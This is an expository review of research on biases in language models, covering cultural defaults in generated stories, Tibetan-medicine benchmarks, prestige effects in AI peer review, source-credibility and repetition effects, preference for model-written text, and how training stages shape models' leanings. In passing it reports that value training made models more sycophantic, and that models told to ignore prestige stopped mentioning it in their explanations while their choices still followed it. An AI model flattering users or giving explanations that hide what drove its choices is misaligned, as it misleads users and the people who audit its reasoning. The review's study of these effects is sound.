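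The most vivid of these contrasts may not be fair comparisons. Mthokozisi is straightening his sheets and Schalk is about to thank his teachers, which suggests that their stories used different openings, one about getting out of bed and the other about the certificate. A character who has just finished school has more reason to think about university. Grok's Nompilo Tshuma, who wakes to a rooster and a text from a former lover, seems to differ from its Schalk in the same way. All three Afrikaner names were also male, so comparing Nompilo with Schalk mixes race with gender.

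McKenna and Tshuma say the patterns were consistent across the stories, and they may well be right. But they illustrate the patterns with quotations rather than counts, each chatbot wrote only one story for each name and opening, and they don't describe checking whether other readers would code the stories the same way. They call their findings "analytically suggestive rather than definitive", which seems right for the stories. A stronger test would be to generate a hundred stories for each name from the same opening and have readers code them with the names hidden.

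The findings about development are easier to check because readers can see whether a response includes a name. When asked how the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds differ, none of the four chatbots mentioned Frantz Fanon, Samir Amin or Achille Mbembe. None set out the argument, associated with Walter Rodney, that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment. All four warned that the terms were too simple, then explained the difference through measures such as income, infrastructure and literacy. Only one of the 16 responses, from Claude, mentioned Dambisa Moyo's *Dead Aid*, a well-known attack on foreign aid.

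The study did not count how often the chatbots named European and American thinkers, and it needs that comparison because short answers to general questions often name no theorists at all. Rodney's theory is also disputed, so leaving it out is different from leaving out an established fact. Still, a student who asks why some countries are called underdeveloped should learn that it is one of the main competing explanations. The study used one response from each chatbot to that question, which gives some evidence that they rarely mention the theory unprompted, but much weaker evidence that they prefer Western thinkers in general.

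### Tibetan medicine and its larger neighbours

In *TreeProbe*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. Tibetan medicine explains illness through three humours (*rlung*, *tripa* and *beken*) and treats it with diet, changes in behaviour, medicines and external therapies. The researchers wrote 4,719 questions in Tibetan about 467 diseases. Of these, 3,289 were multiple-choice, with four options: the correct Tibetan answer, a wrong answer that used Tibetan concepts, an answer from traditional Chinese medicine and one from biomedicine. To get the last two, they gave doctors from each field a description of the case without Tibetan terms and asked for the most likely answer.

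Average accuracy across the seven types of question ranged from 40.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 60.6% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Guessing would give 25%. To see whether errors leaned toward outside traditions, Zhang, Li and colleagues calculated

log [(Chinese answers + biomedical answers + 0.5) / (wrong Tibetan answers + 0.5)].

The 0.5 prevents division by zero. Each question has two outside answers and only one wrong Tibetan answer, so a model that chose among the wrong answers at random would score about log 2, or 0.69 (using natural logarithms, the usual choice for such a measure). That should be the baseline, but the researchers use zero and treat any score above it as drift away from Tibetan medicine. All six models scored above 0.48. A score of 0.48 means that about 62% of the errors were outside answers, less than the 67% expected by chance. Claude's 0.91, the highest score, means about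 71%. These errors show that the models know Tibetan medicine poorly, but they are weak evidence that the models favour outside traditions.

The direction of the errors is more informative, because each question included one option from each outside tradition. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, chose Chinese medicine about 1.7 times as often as biomedicine. DeepSeek and Google's Gemini also leaned toward Chinese medicine, while GPT-5.4 and Claude leaned slightly toward biomedicine, so the models' default isn't always Western. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that models confuse Tibetan medicine with Chinese medicine partly because the two use similar-looking concepts.

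A follow-up test used only treatment questions that a model had already answered correctly and for which experts from all three traditions agreed that comparable treatments existed. Each question then offered one correct treatment from each tradition. Since the questions were clearly about Tibetan medicine, a model that knew the Tibetan answer should have kept it. Four models did so in 72% to 85% of cases, Claude in about 58%, and DeepSeek in about 50%.

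Some of this shortfall probably comes from lucky guesses in the first round. If a model could answer a quarter of the questions without guessing and guessed the rest, it would get about 44% right, which is close to Claude's accuracy on the four kinds of treatment question used here. Over two-fifths of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. If it guessed again on those questions among the three new options, it would choose the Tibetan treatment about 71% of the time overall. Claude chose it only 58% of the time, so guessing doesn't seem to explain the whole shortfall.

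The researchers also replaced each model's favoured outside treatment with a wrong one from the same tradition. DeepSeek still chose the wrong Chinese treatment 40.5% of the time, more often than the correct Tibetan one (24.0%). The other models chose the wrong outside treatment less than 12% of the time, so they mostly stopped favouring the outside tradition when its treatment was wrong.

The test measures whether a model can answer questions about a tradition from within that tradition, not whether Tibetan treatments work. This ability matters to a Tibetan medical student whatever the results of clinical trials.

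### The same paper from another university

*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to give higher scores to articles by authors from large Western countries. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) points out that such gaps may reflect real differences in quality. Researchers can rule out this explanation by keeping the paper the same and changing only its author.

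Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this with 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Nine models rated each paper from 1 to 10 under the names of eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. The researchers then compared the ratings in pairs. These are some of the results for papers that the conference had accepted:

| Model | Higher rating with stronger university | Higher rating with weaker university | Same rating |
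|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

Most ratings didn't change, but when they did, all nine models favoured the stronger university more often than the weaker one. Where they could, the researchers also averaged each model's possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. By this measure, Mistral's Ministral 8B favoured the stronger university in 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one in 26.6%. These percentages show a consistent direction but don't establish that the effect is large, because even a 0.01 difference in the average counts as favouring one university.

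The weaker group included the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, so rank and region are hard to separate. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found a similar penalty within the United States. They had GPT-4o mini assess ten papers under the names of Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. Papers from the less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in the physical, biological and social sciences. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Prestige alone can produce a gap, and neither experiment shows an additional penalty for African universities. Both experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

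Some models favour people from poorer countries when deciding who gets help. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested five models in the role of a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from the Global North and one from the Global South (roughly, Africa, Latin America and much of Asia). Averaged over both orders of the names, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the South 86.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80.5% and GPT-4o 74.8%. Two small models usually chose the person from the North. Llama 3.1 8B chose the person from the South 30.2% of the time and Gemma 14.9%.

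The three larger models seemed to respond more to poverty than to region, since their preference was weak or absent when both countries had the same income. They also approved every request in a pilot where approving one didn't mean denying another. These results are compatible with the bias in peer review, because a model could give a researcher in Ethiopia a dataset out of sympathy without rating her paper about it as credible.

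### When is a preference a bias?

A model is biased if it hedges more about a traditional preparation than about a modern drug with equally good trials behind it. Recommending tablets ahead of the aunt's tea is not biased if trials support the tablets and nobody has tested the tea. The peer-review experiments come closest to testing for this bias, because the papers were identical. The Tibetan test comes less close, because experts judged the treatments comparable but did not show that they worked equally well.

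An answer can be true and still show bias if it leaves out local knowledge that could change a decision, such as an interaction between a tea someone drinks and the tablets they take. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) measured a simple kind of omission, the countries missing from small models' university recommendations. Llama 3.1 8B's recommendations covered 48% of the world's countries and Gemma's only 17.4%. These figures alone don't show that students got worse advice, because many may have had no use for a university in the missing countries.

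By contrast, *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that three models recommended papers by authors from developed and developing countries in about the same proportions as in the real data. But a model can match the published literature perfectly and still omit knowledge that farmers or healers have never published.

A third sign is misdescribing a tradition, which people can detect without agreeing on whether the tradition works. A doctor who thinks the theory of three humours is false can still notice that a model has explained it wrongly. Mistakes alone may only show ignorance, but a model that repeatedly replaces one tradition's ideas with another's may be treating the second as the standard. GLM's errors follow this pattern and lean toward Chinese medicine. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) notes that developers usually evaluate medical models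 in Western settings and in English, so most existing tests would miss such errors. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) acknowledges a Western bias in its own questions.

Medical evidence can also be lopsided, because trials cost money and a company has little reason to pay for one on a plant it can't patent. A model should therefore distinguish "nobody has tested this" from "this doesn't work". A tea made from such a plant may be untested, but showing that it doesn't work would require a trial that found no benefit.

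Lockwood argues that neutral systems are impossible because all knowledge comes from a particular perspective, and that developers should add more perspectives instead of trying to remove bias. This argument is persuasive about which questions researchers ask and which outcomes they value, but less so about results. If a patient treats high blood pressure with tea alone and it is still high after two months, that result doesn't depend on anyone's perspective.

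Deferring to a tradition can be dangerous. In *Towards culturally inclusive healthcare in Peru*, Amazonian healers generally describe their medicine and biomedicine as complementary. One says that plants can heal strong ear pain but may take three days, while a drug can relieve it within half an hour. But that healer also says that patients with strong *brujería*, or sorcery, quickly get worse and die if they receive pharmaceuticals. A chatbot that gave this belief the same weight as medical advice could lead a family to withhold drugs from someone with a treatable infection. The chatbot could instead describe the belief accurately and still tell the family to go to a hospital.

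Deference can also misrepresent the people it is meant to respect. The surveys of traditional medicine found that few users visited a healer, and that common reasons for not going included doubts about healers' expertise and dosing. These doubts are also local knowledge, and a chatbot that presented healers as speaking for their community would leave them out.

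## What do models accept as good evidence?

When a nurse asks a chatbot whether her patient's tea interacts with his tablets, the chatbot may have to choose between web pages that disagree. Claude often expresses values such as rigour in conversation, but a model can express such values and still rely on the wrong page. Researchers therefore give models conflicting evidence and change one feature at a time, such as who published it, whether it has references, or whether a person wrote it.

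### Changing only the source

Suppose one table gives the opening year of the Tarnwick Bridge as 1962 and another gives it as 1968. The bridge doesn't exist, so a model can't have learned the answer in training, and both years are equally plausible. A researcher asks when the bridge opened and records the probability the model assigns to each year. 1962 gets 52% when no sources are named. The researcher then attributes the 1962 table to the Tarnwick Roads Department and the 1968 table to an anonymous social media user, changing nothing else. If 1962 now gets 70%, the labels have raised its probability by 18 percentage points. Repeating both steps with the tables in the opposite order cancels out any bias toward the first table.

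Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran this kind of experiment with 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. Their 13 open models generally trusted government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They preferred any named source to none. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Eleven of the 13 still ranked the sources this way when they could also reply that nobody could answer the question.

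None of this has to be a bias, because a roads department probably does know when its bridge opened. Suppose such departments are right 95% of the time and anonymous users 60% of the time. If they disagree and one of them must be right, the chance that it is the department is

(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 93%.

A second user who independently agreed with the first would lower this only to 89%, and the same user repeating the claim shouldn't lower it at all. But when Schuster and colleagues showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models came to prefer it to the government's. Repetition shifted their answers by 30 points on average. Showing a table from each of two different users had a similar effect (34 points), while naming both users above a single table shifted answers by only 6 points. So the models responded mostly to seeing the same text twice, and hardly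 to how many users it came from.

Letting repetition change how they rank sources is a clear mistake by the models, and a worrying one for chatbots that search the web, where many sites copy the same story. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Further training worked better and, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, removed up to 79% of the effect in one small model.

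### Real news outlets

Invented sources have no reputation, so tests that use them can't show how models treat real sources such as the BBC or Fox News. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) labelled equivalent content with the names of real outlets, journals and shops, and had 12 models choose between the labelled items. Some of the models' preferences were sensible. For example, they chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but 19% when they were about computer vision.

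The results for news were more troubling. The researchers took 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same story, and had models pick one of the three articles for each event. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When they swapped the outlets' names, the choices largely followed the names, so models picked a right-leaning article much more often when it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

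Whether this tilt is an epistemic bias depends on how reliable the outlets are, which the experiment did not measure. Expert ratings are a rough measure of reliability. Yang and Menczer (2025), whose work Khan and colleagues build on, had models score the credibility of outlets without showing them any articles. The models' scores agreed only moderately with the experts' ratings and tended to favour liberal outlets.

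A model's ratings of outlets may also be a poor guide to which sources it will choose. Khan and colleagues found wide variation in how closely models' stated source preferences matched their actual choices. Even an accurate rating describes an outlet as a whole, so it can't show that one of the outlet's articles is better than a rival's. A model given both articles could judge that by reading them.

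### References can make a true claim less believable

In an early test, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) paired contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with conflicting pages from a Google search. A page's relevance to the question did much more to persuade models than its style did. Features such as scientific references or a confident tone had either no effect or a negative one.

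A much larger experiment found that references do affect models' answers, often for the worse. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real and invented references to true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. A grader model counted the wrong responses from seven models. Adding an invented reference to a true claim raised every model's error rate, for example by 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. Real references also raised the error rate for six of the seven.

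Khurana and colleagues describe this as models denying facts under pressure from authority. For Claude, GPT and Llama, suspicion seems a better explanation, because invented references made these models about 7 to 14 points more accurate on false claims. If a reference leads a model to reject more claims, both true and false, the model probably doubts whatever the reference is attached to. Some doubt is reasonable, since half of the references came from a different field than the claim, but a bad reference doesn't make a true claim false. Suspicion can't explain the results for the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, which made more mistakes on both kinds of claim.

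The prestige of the journal in the reference hardly mattered, and neither did the apparent nationality of the author's surname.

### Famous papers

Prestige matters much more when a model recommends something to read. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 computer-science queries, each with ten papers to choose from. The study swapped the authors, venues and citation counts of prestigious and obscure papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed 39.2% of the time, more often than not toward a paper with more impressive credentials. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

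In a pilot test with three small models, the journal or conference had the most influence, followed by the authors' h-indices (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written) and then the paper's citation count. The authors' institutions had almost no influence. By contrast, Howell and colleagues found that institution was the most important identity cue in peer review. Perhaps an institution's name matters mainly when a model has no better sign of prestige.

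The models kept relying on prestige even when told to ignore it. The instruction made them mention fame much less in their explanations but changed their choices far less, so someone who checked only the explanations would underestimate how much prestige affected their choices. For the three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mild version of the instruction made the choices more sensitive to prestige.

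Models also favour famous papers when they supply references from memory. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citation sentences from 1,746 papers about language processing and had six models write replacements. The papers that models cited to support a claim had up to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers that people cited for the same purpose. The models were also less critical, turning between 13% and 31% of the sentences that contrasted or disputed earlier work into sentences that supported it. They made the opposite change in only 4% to 8% of cases.

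The preference for famous papers may partly reflect what models can remember. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the real papers cited by ten models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. Training text mentions famous papers more often, so a model is more likely to recall their titles correctly. The study by Liu and colleagues compared citation counts only for references that had a match in a large database. Between 18% and 60% of the models' references had no match, compared with 13% of the human ones.

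Human citations aren't a neutral standard either, because people cited themselves or direct collaborators 7% to 10% of the time. The models cited the paper's authors or their collaborators less than 2% of the time.

### Text by people and text by models

The author of a text can affect how it is judged, either through the writing itself or through a label saying who or what wrote it. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the writing by having five models choose between products, scientific papers or films using unlabelled descriptions. In each choice, a person had written one description and a model had written the other. The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the model-written description.

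| Description written by | Item | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

The paper abstracts are the closest of these to scientific evidence. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so better writing may explain part of the models' preference for them. It can't easily explain the product results, where people mostly preferred the human-written descriptions. The figures for people's preferences are rough because they come from only 13 research assistants. All five models are also now old.

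Models seem to favour model-written text in general, with little or no extra preference for their own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with the same data, in which five models each judged descriptions written by all five. For products, models chose the model-written description 78.8% of the time when they had written it themselves and 77.5% when another model had. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, and the data make an advantage much above 4 points unlikely. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can recompute the figures from public data.

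In a 2024 question-answering test that Żatuchin also analysed, models favoured passages they had written themselves. But a model's own passage repeated the answer the model would have given anyway, so the models may have favoured the content rather than their own writing.

Models are less likely to choose a passage when it is labeled as AI-written. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 13 models compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, with GPT-4's versions of them. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% with the labels swapped. The swing between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 points for the models and 13.7 points for 556 people. The study tested literary style, and a label such as "AI-generated" might have a different effect on a report about a drug trial.

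### Forecasting the war in Ukraine

A model with no preference between sources can still give a biased answer if the material it receives is biased. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. A contract there might pay $1 if Russia captures a town by a certain date, and a price of 8 cents implies a chance of about 8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini had to predict later prices in 65 markets about territory.

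The models overestimated the chance of capture by an average of 2.0 percentage points when they had only a description of the market and its current price, and by 3.4 points with English-language material. That material included news articles, but also a price chart, a map of the war and traders' comments, so news may not explain the whole increase. The increase was significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

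These errors are relative to the market price, which itself overestimated capture by 3.5 points compared with what happened. Khandoga and colleagues used prices as their main baseline because only three of the 65 markets ended in capture, too few to compare models reliably. Both errors are in the same direction, so they should roughly add up, to about 5.5 points without the English material and 6.9 with it. The researchers instead compare the models' 2.0 points with the market's 3.5 and conclude that the models started out more accurate than the market. That conclusion doesn't follow if the 2.0 points are measured from the market price.

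The best evidence that the bias came from the material comes from a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose training data covered the period after the events. When the English material shifted this model's predictions toward capture, the shift was wrong 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 72% for the other three models, so the later training data did not prevent the error. The English material also did not make predictions about diplomacy worse, which suggests that the problem was specific to coverage of the fighting.

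Adding reports from Ukrainian military sources and bloggers reduced the overestimate in all three main models, although the improvement in accuracy was not significant. Because these sources support one side in the war, their slant may have offset the slant in the English material. That would improve the average prediction without making the evidence more reliable.

### When is a label enough?

Relying on a source's name is reasonable when a model can't check the claim, as with the opening date of the bridge. It is harder to defend when the model gives the name more weight than something it can see. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, several of them from 2026, search the web for products, hotels and scientific papers. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met.

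The researchers then looked at pairs of results in which one met exactly one more requirement than the other and the searching model selected only one. When the worse result came from a source the model generally favoured and the better one from a source it avoided, the model typically chose the worse result 68% of the time. This fell to 2% when the sources were reversed and was 19% when the model had no clear preference between them.

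Results from different sites differ in many ways, so Song and colleagues also swapped only the source names in pairs of results that met the same requirements. The model was 9 to 21 points more likely to choose a paper under a favoured name than under an unfavoured one, and 19 to 65 points more likely to choose a product.

A shop's name can still be useful if a description leaves something out. When a product had no listed price, models sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop usually has low prices. That is a fair guess, but it should stop mattering once the price is known. When both products had the same acceptable price, Tulu 3 8B's rate of choosing the favoured shop fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%. Qwen may also have been guessing about delivery or returns, but with a preference that strong, little in the description could change its choice.

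Models may rely on names partly because they are poor at judging weak evidence by its content. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models' confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable their evidence was.

A chatbot answering the nurse's question about the tea could reasonably open a health agency's page before a forum post. But if the page doesn't mention the plant, and the post links to a trial of the plant taken with the same tablets, the chatbot should read the trial.

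## Where do the leanings come from?

A chatbot's tendency to recommend the city job, or to rely on a health agency over a forum, could come from any stage of training. To find out which stage matters, a researcher would change one stage, keep everything else the same, and see whether the tendency changes. Leading companies disclose too little for outsiders to do this with their models, so most of the evidence comes from small open ones.

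### The corpus

The direct test would be to pretrain two copies of a model on different text and then give both the same post-training. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, shows that a very unusual corpus can produce very unusual answers. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Feng and colleagues that the political slant of pretraining text predicts how a model later behaves on contested topics.

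The corpus may also explain why a model keeps giving the same answer to an open-ended request, such as one for a metaphor about time. Many researchers attribute this repetition to post-training, but *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that post-training mostly brings out preferences the base model already has.

Researchers taught a small Llama base model to follow instructions with about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The model still had a favourite image for four of the five. The researchers then added one metaphor about each topic to the examples. When the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's metaphors, while its sixth favourite appeared in 1% to 12% when added instead. An example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the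 model still called time a river.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that examples can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That is too strong, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor did eventually introduce a preference, and companies train models on far more examples.

The researchers also had the Llama base model complete a sentence beginning "time is", and it offered varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors were about rivers. The cheerful opening seems to make the model write like an assistant and use an assistant's clichés. The model may have learned some of this from earlier chatbots, since recent pretraining text includes their output.

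A model could favour one metaphor for time without preferring growth to connection. But the experiment suggests that base models that look neutral may have leanings that appear only when the prompt makes them write as an assistant.

### Example answers and human ratings

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Then people or other models choose the better of two answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones.

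*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence about this stage. It compares nine models' answers to 1,498 US opinion poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The score depends on how far a model's answers would have to move along the scale to match a group's. For example, if half of a group chooses the first of four options and half chooses the second, but the model always chooses the first, half of the model's answers would have to move one step out of a possible three. The score is then 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

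Compared with base models, models tuned on human feedback matched liberal, educated and wealthy people better than they matched other groups. OpenAI's base model davinci had a match score of 0.772 with very conservative people and 0.768 with very liberal ones. For the tuned model text-davinci-003, the scores were 0.661 and 0.711, a larger drop for conservatives. Part of the drop for both groups probably comes from the tuned model's uniform answers. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which makes it a poor match for any group whose members disagree with one another.

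This comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings, because some of the tuned models had also learned from example answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through each stage of training and found that supervised fine-tuning, which uses such examples, generally set their values, and that later training on preferences rarely changed them. Some of the shift people attribute to raters may therefore come from whoever wrote the examples.

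Researchers can isolate the effect of the ratings by reversing them while keeping the answers the same. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, using four public collections of rated answers. For each of 15 values, such as honesty, they kept the pairs of answers in which only one expressed the value. If that answer had been rated worse, they reversed the rating. They then trained eight open models on these pairs.

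Models rewarded for expressing one value expressed it more, along with related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Rewarding any of the 15 values also made the models more validating and sycophantic, so a company that rewards curiosity could unintentionally make its model more flattering.

This seems to conflict with the finding that preference training rarely changes values, but the original ratings suggest an explanation. When only one answer in a pair expressed honesty, that answer lost 55% of the time. When only one expressed creativity, it won 51% of the time. Ordinary ratings may have little effect on a model's values because they don't consistently reward or penalize expressing any of them.

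Arora and colleagues used a rule to change the ratings, so their experiment can't show what difference the raters themselves make. To test that, researchers could have liberals and conservatives rate the same answers, then train a copy of one model on each group's ratings.

### Reward models trained for truth

People can't rate every answer a chatbot produces in training, so developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Its scores then guide the chatbot's training. If the reward model leans left, the chatbot may learn to lean left too.

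*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Since the models had learned from human preferences, the lean could have come from the raters.

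The researchers then removed human preferences from the process. They trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods. They used base models of three sizes, making 12 combinations of dataset and size. In 11 of the 12, the reward model still gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models.

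There are at least three possible explanations. One is that the truth datasets contained political content. The researchers found such content in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and removed it before training. A second is that the reward models responded to style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalize the word. The researchers tested this with a very simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the dataset of obvious facts but no clear pattern on the other three.

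The third explanation is that left-leaning claims are true more often and the models learned this. The results by topic don't fit this well. Truth should affect the lean most on climate change, where the evidence settles a good deal, and least on the death penalty, where much of the dispute is moral. Adding each topic's effect to the overall effect gives a left lean of 0.07 reward points on climate change, a left lean of 0.23 on labour unions, and a right lean of 0.15 on the death penalty. The lean on unions is especially hard to explain this way, because facts about Wikipedia entries and school science can hardly settle whether unions are good.

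Fulay and colleagues leave the cause of the lean open. Their experiment doesn't establish that the truth data were biased or that truth favours the left. The base models may have already associated some political positions with reliable-sounding text, or GPT-3.5 may have worded the left-leaning statements more like facts. Training on the same datasets with the true and false labels shuffled would be a useful check. If the lean remained, learning to recognise truth couldn't be its cause.

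### Written principles

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a constitution, a set of written principles that the model uses to evaluate and revise its own answers. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested whether the resulting values belong to a particular culture. He asked Claude Sonnet 4 the 55 World Values Survey questions whose answers differ most between countries, five times each.

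Claude's answers were most like those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers, Claude was outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. These are some of the examples:

| Question | Claude | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| Is the death penalty justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
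| Should incomes be more equal? (1 to 10, lower means more equal) | 2 | 4.37 to 9.37 |
| Drug addicts as neighbours (1 objects, 2 doesn't) | 2 | 1.01 to 1.64 |

Pourdavood calls this "beyond-human extremity", which is misleading because the ranges are of national averages, not individual answers. The country that averaged 9.02 on homosexuality must include people who answered 10. The question about neighbours is an even clearer case. It has only two answers, both outside the range, so Claude would have counted as extreme whichever one it consistently chose. The answer on incomes is more informative, since 2 isn't the end of the scale and the nearest national average is more than two points away.

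The advice experiment is closer to how people use chatbots. Pourdavood turned each question into a personal dilemma. In one, a father's 19-year-old son has just told him he is gay. Pourdavood then added a sentence placing the user in one of 12 countries. In three-quarters of the comparisons with survey data, naming the country didn't change the position implied by Claude's advice. When the position did change, it moved toward the country's values 60% of the time. A single sentence about location is a weak test, though, because a father in Egypt who asks for help may not share the average Egyptian's view.

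The constitution could plausibly produce such answers. A model that always chooses the "least discriminatory" response will tend to end up at one end of a scale about discrimination. But the study tested only Claude models, and it can't separate the constitution's effect from the effects of the corpus or the human ratings. Pourdavood notes that the constitution would be a less likely cause if models trained without one gave similarly extreme answers. The Economist's map weakly suggests that they do, since most of its 25 models were farther out than most Western democracies, and only some came from Anthropic. But other developers use written principles too.

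A proper test of whether a model's leanings come from its constitution would be to train the same model with two different constitutions. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 experiment, came close. About 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution, and the model trained on it showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the researchers' own version. The wording of a constitution therefore seems to matter. Because all the participants were American, the experiment can't show how a constitution written in Bangladesh or Nigeria would affect a model.

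### Do models reflect their creators?

Developers choose the corpus, example answers, raters and principles, so one might expect a model to share its developer's outlook. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) supports this view. The study has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026).

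The researchers had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. They also tagged the figures with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

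Western models were relatively positive about figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. When Chinese models wrote in Chinese and American models wrote in English, the American models favoured figures including Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison varies both language and developer, but Buyl and colleagues also found differences when they looked at each separately.

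The evidence that individual companies influence their models' leanings is weaker. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures and xAI's Grok favoured nationalist ones, which fits the companies' reputations. But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, which few people would have predicted from the companies' politics. Each model also rated its own text, so a low score might reflect how the model rates descriptions more than how it writes them.

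*Made-in China, Thinking in America*, by contrast, found that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. It compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people from the two countries, using a questionnaire about moral priorities, such as care and loyalty, and 19 survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or tax cheating are justifiable. On the survey questions, the gap was only about a tenth smaller for models from Chinese companies. Writing to the models in Chinese or telling them they were Chinese also made little difference.

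The moral questionnaire is not a very reliable measure, because even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. But every model's answers were closer to the Americans' by a much larger margin.

Both studies can be right, partly because they compare different things. If the Chinese public scored 2 on some scale, the American public 6, Chinese models 7 and American models 9, comparing the models with one another would show that they differ by country. Comparing them with people would show that they are all closer to Americans.

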